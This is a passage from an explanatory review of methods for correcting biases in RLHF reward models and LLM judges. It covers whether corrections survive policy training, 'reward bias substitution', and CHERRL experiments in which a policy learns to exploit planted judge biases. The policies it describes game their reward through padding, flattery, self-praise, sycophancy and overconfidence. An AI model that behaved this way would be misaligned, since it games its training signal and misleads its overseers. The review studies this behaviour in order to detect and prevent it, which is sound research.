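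| Patterning, 15 targets | Gemma 2 9B | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | −4.3 |
| SteerRM, largest gain of six models | Llama 3.1 8B | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 | Not reported |
| Patterning, weights from the 9B model | Gemma 2 2B | −17.7 | −1.3 | +16.0 | −3.2 |
| SteerRM | Gemma 2 2B | −4.3 | −0.1 | +5.7 | Not reported |

These figures don't establish that patterning is better. The larger models have different base networks, and even the two Gemma 2 2B reward models were trained differently. Patterning also uses RM-Bench to compute its weights, so it is tested on the same benchmark it was optimized for. When Sun and colleagues chose SteerRM's features from RM-Bench answers, the gain on hard pairs reached 13.2 points for one Llama-based model, close to patterning's 14.2. With three targets, patterning lost about as much on easy pairs as it gained on hard ones.

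The results behind this average also differ widely between subjects. In chat, patterning with three targets left accuracy on easy and hard pairs almost equal, at 65.5% and 65.9%, so style no longer gave either side a clear advantage. In code, accuracy on hard pairs rose only from 29.1% to 29.4%.

The worst side effect was on safety questions that a model should answer instead of refusing, where accuracy on the easy pairs fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer had beaten a short refusal. Patterning had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 overall, and had reversed more than a quarter of their labels. Restoring their weights to 1 cut the drop from 44.1 to 13.3 points without reducing the gain on hard pairs. This kind of diagnosis is harder with the other methods, because their edits aren't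 tied to individual training examples.

Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours, and each new target requires retraining. Developers can reuse the weights in other models to some extent. Weights from the 9B model raised accuracy on hard pairs by 13.6 points in Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ most in what a developer must supply before starting:

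| Method | Known in advance | Data needed | Retraining | Main side effect or open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe penalty | The bias | Answers labelled for the bias | Probe only | Effect on general performance |
| Projection | The bias | Answers with and without the feature, from roughly 500 questions per dataset | None | Can remove useful information along with the bias |
| SteerRM | The bias | 500 matched pairs and an existing sparse autoencoder | None | Lower accuracy where style favours the correct answer |
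| BiasReducer | A list of possible biases | Preference pairs, controlled rewrites and unlabelled target answers | Encoder only | May overcorrect towards plain answers |
| Patterning | A benchmark that exposes the bias | Benchmark pairs with known better answers, and the original preference data | Whole reward model | Large losses on some kinds of question |

Projection is the obvious method to try first for a known bias with a clear verbal marker, such as hedging. It takes little effort, and a developer can adjust its strength or undo it. BiasReducer makes more sense when several familiar biases may be present and the developer doesn't know which ones matter for a given set of answers. Patterning is worth the effort mainly when the developer can test for a bias but can't isolate it with an edit, or wants to know which training pairs cause it.

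None of these methods would discover a preference for triple spaces or goblins unless somebody had first put it on a list or into a benchmark. Sycophancy also remains difficult, even though it is a well-known bias. BiasReducer includes an edit for it, but a lower overall rate of sycophancy doesn't show whether the reward model still agrees with users who are right. A useful test would report agreement with users who are right separately from agreement with users who are wrong, as Fein and colleagues did.

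## Whether a correction holds after a policy is trained on it

A correction that works on a fixed set of test answers (the audit distribution) can still fail on the answers a policy writes after training on the corrected scores (the policy-induced distribution). *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that RLHF applies the reward model only to the current policy's answers to the training prompts, so accuracy measured on other prompts or answers may be misleading.

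Suppose 1% of the answers in a test set contain invented statistics, and the reward model gives each of them an undeserved bonus of 0.5. If every test pair has at most one such answer, the error can affect only about 2% of pairs. But at beta = 0.1, the bonus multiplies the odds of an invented statistic by about 148, so a policy that started with them in 1% of its answers would end with them in about 60%.

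### Benchmark accuracy as a predictor

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy. They made ten reward models from the same Llama 3 network, reversing a different share of the preference labels for each. Each model in turn served as the true standard, with the other nine as imperfect stand-ins for it. For each of the 90 combinations, they measured how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved when it was optimised against the stand-in:

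share of gain = (true score using the stand-in − starting score) / (true score using the true standard − starting score)

If a policy scores 2.0 at the start, 5.0 after optimisation against the true standard and 3.5 after optimisation against the stand-in, the stand-in produces half the gain that the true standard does (1.5 points out of 3.0).

Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation with this share of 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. The paper also reports Kendall's τ, which implies that the more accurate of two stand-in reward models produced the better policy about 83% of the time under best-of-N and 73% under PPO, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy therefore helps predict which policy will be better, but reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

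These figures may overstate how well accuracy indicates bias, because randomly reversed labels don't teach a reward model to favour any particular feature. A reward model with scattered errors can have the same accuracy as one that consistently overvalues length, but a policy can exploit the consistent error much more easily.

Wen and colleagues tried to improve the test by using answers from the language model that the developer plans to train, sampled before optimisation. The correlation fell to 0.64 under best-of-N and rose slightly to 0.65 under PPO. The quality of the test answers mattered more. The most predictive tests compared very good answers with middling ones for PPO, and middling answers with poor ones for best-of-N. This makes sense if PPO pushes the policy further towards high-scoring answers, where the reward model's errors would matter most.

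Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared four reward models that differed in size and training data. Two learned from UltraFeedback alone and two from a mixture of datasets. The researchers used each one to pick the best of 16 answers and then to train a 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO:

| Reward model | RewardBench | Average with best-of-16 | Average after PPO |
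|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score trained the weakest policy. RewardBench ranked only one of the six pairs of reward models in the same order as PPO, while best-of-16 ranked four in the same order. But the PPO averages differ by only 1.2 points, so another training run could easily change their order. The results are stronger evidence that a large gain on RewardBench can bring little improvement in the policy than that RewardBench ranks reward models backwards.

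### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

Neither experiment tested a bias correction. Lamparth and colleagues did, using the simplest one, a fixed charge for length. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on UltraFeedback prompts, with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and this adjusted reward:

adjusted reward = r − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

At λ = 8, an answer 100 tokens longer than another must score 8 points higher to tie. The researchers trained the policy with GRPO, which draws several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They ran 600 steps with λ at 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value.

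| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, free-form factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so at 0.5 confidence does not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. After training with the penalty, the policy was slightly more confident, but its confidence was a weaker guide to correctness and its TriviaQA answers were much less accurate. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only answer length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA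 accuracy at the starting model's level, which rules out RLHF alone as the cause.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Correcting one bias shifts optimisation pressure onto another feature that the reward model also favours. Here, hedges add words and reward models tend to penalise them, so a length penalty gives the policy a second reason to drop them.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. A policy that has to write less may leave out reasoning it needs to reach the right answer, which would lower accuracy on free-form questions even if confidence had no effect on the reward. Repeating the runs without the reward model's penalty on hedging would help separate the two explanations.

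The penalty may also have targeted a bias that this reward model didn't have. Fein and colleagues had found that a similar Skywork model already penalised verbose solutions to maths problems. With 12 runs, chance is an unlikely explanation for the changes, but all the runs used the same starting policy, reward model and set of prompts.

Length is also linked to sycophancy in language models' answers. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged every poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster anyway were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy. In the GRPO runs, however, the penalty caused no statistically significant change in sycophancy. A correlation between two features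 can suggest how a correction might change a policy, but it doesn't establish that the change will occur.

### Two published corrections tested again

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections on five reward models, using best-of-N to select answers. One was Huang and colleagues' post-hoc calibration, which predicts a score from an answer's length and subtracts it from the reward model's score.

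On AlpacaEval prompts, calibration reduced the average strength of the pooled correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037, almost eliminating the bias by that measure. But a policy chooses among answers to the same prompt, and the within-prompt correlations were less encouraging. After calibration, the four newer reward models all had a negative correlation, meaning they favoured shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all five reward models had a positive correlation after calibration, and for the four newer ones it was larger than before.

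The quality of the selected answers improved in some cases and declined in others. On AlpacaEval, the length-controlled win rate rose above the uncalibrated level for two reward models and fell below it for two others. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one reward model. Two of the declines were larger than the researchers' allowance for noise.

These results fit the known weakness of calibration, which pools answers to different prompts. Lamparth and colleagues didn't report a best-of-N test of a version of calibration estimated within each prompt.

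The second correction, the activation edit of Fein and colleagues, removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's final activations. It did better, improving measured quality for four of the five reward models, though quality fell in at least one setting. One likely reason is that the direction is derived from verbose and concise versions of the same solution, so differences between prompts can't distort it. Several of the researchers who ran the comparison also developed the edit, so an independent test would be useful.

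Neither re-test measured whether the selected answers had become more confident or more sycophantic. Where quality fell, the results therefore can't show whether the correction moved the bias elsewhere or removed something useful.

### Six ways a correction can turn out

To classify the outcomes, Lamparth and colleagues compare two policies, one trained on the original reward model and one on the corrected version. They look at the change in true quality and at any change in spurious features other than the one the correction targeted:

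| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No visible effect | Neutral substitution |
| Declines | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They classify the GRPO result as harmful substitution, using TriviaQA accuracy as a stand-in for true quality.

Overcorrection may occur because the correction is too strong, in which case a weaker version would improve quality. It may also occur because the feature was partly useful, as length often is, in which case even a weak correction can remove something readers wanted. Testing several strengths can distinguish these causes. If quality falls steadily as the correction gets stronger, weakening the correction only makes the loss of quality smaller.

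The categories treat any change in another spurious feature as a redirection, even an improvement. If a length correction also made a policy less overconfident, the result would count as contaminated success at best. A developer therefore needs to know the direction and size of each change as well as the category.

### Why a fixed test can't tell them apart

Lamparth and colleagues prove that a fixed test can't always distinguish these outcomes, even when it includes the true quality of every answer. They construct four cases with the same test answers, reward model and correction, but different starting policies. Any statistic computed from the test answers is the same in all four cases, but the trained policies end up in different categories.

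A version of their example has three features, namely length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds the three together, although only quality matters, and the correction removes length. In the test answers, the features are unrelated to one another. In the starting policies' answers, length may be correlated with the other two:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Confidence before and after the correction | Quality before and after the correction | Outcome |
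|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Successful correction |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 1.1 → 1.0 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 | Overcorrection |

Confidence and quality are averages for the trained policies at beta = 1, in standard deviations above the starting policy's average. The trained policy's average for a feature is found by multiplying each bonus in the reward by the correlation between the bonus's feature and the feature being averaged, then adding the results. In the third row, confidence before the correction is 1 × (−0.5) from the length bonus plus 1 × 1 from the confidence bonus, or 0.5. Long answers from this starting policy tend to be less confident, so the length bonus lowered confidence, and removing it raises confidence to 1.

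Lamparth and colleagues get simple formulas in the example by assuming that features are normally distributed and that the policy reaches the exact optimum under the KL penalty. The theorem needs only one set of cases that a fixed test can't distinguish, and the normal distribution makes such a set easy to construct.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that the same test result is compatible with several outcomes, but not how often each one occurs, so fixed tests can still be useful. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, accuracy still helped predict which of two reward models would train the better policy. A fixed test can also rule out a bad correction with little compute. If a reward model still prefers the longer of two otherwise equivalent answers after a length correction, there is little reason to train a policy to check whether the bias has gone.

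The proof also relies on a test that contains no information about the starting policy. Public benchmarks such as RewardBench and RM-Bench fit this description because they use the same answers whichever policy a developer plans to train. Lamparth and colleagues report that research on RewardBench 2 found that high scores can fail to carry over to PPO when the reward model and the policy come from different model families. The theorem describes this kind of dependence on the starting policy.

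If the test answers come from the starting policy, a developer can estimate the trained policy's behaviour without training it, using the formula for the optimum to weight each answer by exp(reward / beta). Suppose four sampled answers to a prompt have corrected scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1, and only the last is overconfident. At beta = 0.5, their weights are 1, 1, 1 and 7.4, so overconfident answers should rise from 25% of the total to about 71%.

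At beta = 0.1, the last answer's weight would be about 22,000, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on that one answer. Lamparth and colleagues accept the method in principle but warn that it becomes unreliable when the trained policy favours answers that the starting policy rarely writes. The method is therefore most useful for light training, where the policy stays close to its starting point and the risk is already lower.

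#### The choice of test answers

Many corrections estimate the bias from a set of test answers, so the choice of those answers affects the correction itself as well as the evaluation of its result. In another example by Lamparth and colleagues, the reward depends on both length and the square of length, so extra length can lower the score of a short answer and raise the score of a longer one. When the test answers have average length, the estimated bias is positive, so the correction subtracts a bonus for length, and the trained policy gets worse. When the test answers are 1.5 standard deviations shorter, the estimate is negative, so the same method adds a bonus for length, and the policy improves.

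Real reward models also have curved relationships with length. Zhao and colleagues, for example, found that the bonus for length levels off among longer answers. A straight-line correction estimated from long answers would therefore be too weak for a policy that starts out writing short ones.

#### Corrections that weaken the reward

A correction can appear to reduce reward hacking just by shrinking the scores, as the combined activation edits of Fein and colleagues did in one reward model. At the same beta, smaller scores keep the policy closer to its starting model, so it has less opportunity to exploit any bias.

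Lamparth and colleagues define a version of the correction that rescales the corrected scores to their original spread, which makes the comparison fairer. A developer could also train policies at several values of beta and compare those at the same distance from the starting model. Without one of these checks, an improvement might come from weaker optimisation, which the developer could have obtained by changing beta.

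### What a sufficient test needs

A second theorem shows that evaluating the trained policies as well is enough to identify the outcome. The evaluator needs answers from a policy trained on the original reward model and from one trained on the corrected version, the true quality of those answers, and a complete list of the spurious features. The average changes in quality and in each feature then determine which category the outcome belongs to.

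The proof is short because the categories are defined by those same changes. The theorem is useful in practice because it specifies what to measure, but the measurements it requires are difficult. If true quality were easy to measure, there would be little need for a reward model. Developers have to rely on human judges, factual questions or LLM judges, and a judge that favours confident wording may record substitution as an improvement.

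Nobody has a complete list of spurious features. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that a good result shows only that no substitution occurred among the measured features. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, but tracking those three would not have caught triple spaces or goblins. Automated searches could help by comparing answers from the two trained policies and proposing new features to count.

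Averages can also hide changes. If a correction makes a policy more confident on medical questions and less confident on maths, average confidence may stay the same. Breaking the results down by subject would show this, but it requires more answers and increases the chance of a false alarm.

For practical use, Lamparth and colleagues recommend running the corrected reward model with best-of-N or a short period of PPO or GRPO, on at least two starting policies from different model families, because a correction that helps one policy can harm another. Best-of-N takes less compute, but it only selects among answers that the starting policy already writes, so it would be unlikely to reveal a feature that becomes common only after many rounds of training.

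The same approach applies to DPO, where the policy's own probabilities define an implicit reward. A developer can train one policy with ordinary DPO and another with a length correction, then compare their quality and other features.

### Evidence missing from 30 published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works. Five showed the policy's quality falling in at least one setting, including the two corrections that they re-tested themselves. Twelve others reported better quality but didn't measure enough of the other spurious features to rule out that the policy had started exploiting one of those instead. The remaining 13 didn't measure the change in the policy's quality.

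These missing measurements don't show that the corrections failed, and the twelve that improved policies may well have worked. A correction with a side effect can still be worth using if it improves quality a lot and the side effect is small.

Lamparth and colleagues found no surveyed work that measured how its correction changed the confidence of the trained policy's answers. This is the most relevant omission because shortening answers tends to remove hedges. Leng and colleagues did measure stated confidence after PPO, but as the target of their correction, not as a side effect. Future tests of length corrections could fill this gap with fairly little extra work by asking the trained policies factual questions, recording the confidence stated in each answer, and checking whether the answers are correct.

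### Biases that a policy may never reach

Tests on fixed answers can also exaggerate a problem, because a policy may never write the answers that a bias rewards, as with triple spaces. The formula for the optimal policy can overstate the effect of a bias on such rare answers. At beta = 0.02, a bonus of 0.5 multiplies an answer's relative probability by e²⁵, or about 72 billion. In theory, this would raise an answer's probability from one in a trillion to about 7%. In a training run, the policy would almost certainly never write that answer, so the bonus would have no effect.

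*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses planted biases to study training in which an LLM judge scores answers against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. This approach needs no reward model trained on people's choices, but the policy can still exploit the judge's biases. The paper cites earlier reports of such exploitation, including work by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026). The behaviours reported in this line of research include padding, flattery and self-praise.

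In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has or when a policy starts to exploit them. The researchers therefore built a test environment, CHERRL, in which they add a known bias to the reward:

biased reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the feature, otherwise 0)

The researchers recorded the two parts of the reward separately, so they could see when the total rose while the ordinary score stalled or fell. The four features were particular words, a set format, blessing phrases and praise for the answer itself. The researchers planted each feature while training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with GRPO on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions.

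The policy learned to exploit the planted bias in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were blessing phrases in the instruction-following task and the set format in the health task. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy rarely produced these features in those tasks and might have found them with more training. A developer auditing the judge could therefore have correctly identified either bias even though the policy did not learn to exploit it in a training run of that length.

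The timing also varied widely, with exploitation starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. To explain this, the researchers looked at the first 60 steps, before any exploitation had begun, and calculated an odds ratio:

odds ratio = odds of the feature in successful answers / odds of the feature in unsuccessful answers

An odds ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers. Suppose 40% of successful answers and 25% of unsuccessful ones contain a word. The odds are 0.67 and 0.33, so the ratio is 2. Training the policy to succeed would then make the word more common even before the policy responded to the bonus for it.

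The results for the instruction-following task fit this account:

| Planted bias | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Set format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Across the six settings, exploitation generally came later when the ratio was lower, though the order wasn't perfect and six cases are too few to establish a rule. The pattern suggests that the most urgent biases to correct are those involving features that already accompany good answers, such as length in ordinary reward models.

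How quickly a policy learns to exploit a bias may also depend on how easily it can produce the rewarded feature. When the researchers asked the untrained policy directly for each feature, it produced the particular words, blessing phrases and self-praise at least 95% of the time, but the set format only 66% of the time. Exploitation of the format also spread more slowly after it began. A more capable policy might learn it faster, so a bias that is harmless when a developer trains a small model may become harmful when they train a larger one on the same judge.

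A bias that takes a long time to appear can still do serious damage. On the health benchmark, training with the bias towards self-praise lowered the policy's score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4. On an instruction-following benchmark, the same bias lowered the score from 31.7 to 23.7, while training without a planted bias raised it to 33.3.

Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses an LLM judge to compare answers, didn't reliably detect the damage. The self-praising policy from the instruction-following task scored 10.5, and the policy trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. The researchers suggest that the judge may share some of the preferences the policy had learned to exploit.

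CHERRL makes exploitation easier to see than it would be in practice. A simple yes-or-no check awards the planted bonus, which is large considering that an answer needed an ordinary score of only just above 0.5 to count as successful. The "clean" score also comes from an LLM judge, which has its own biases, so it only approximates true quality. But a developer can use part of the method without planting anything, by counting known features in the policy's answers throughout training. If a feature quickly becomes more common among the highest-scoring answers while an independent measure of quality stalls, the policy has probably begun to exploit it.
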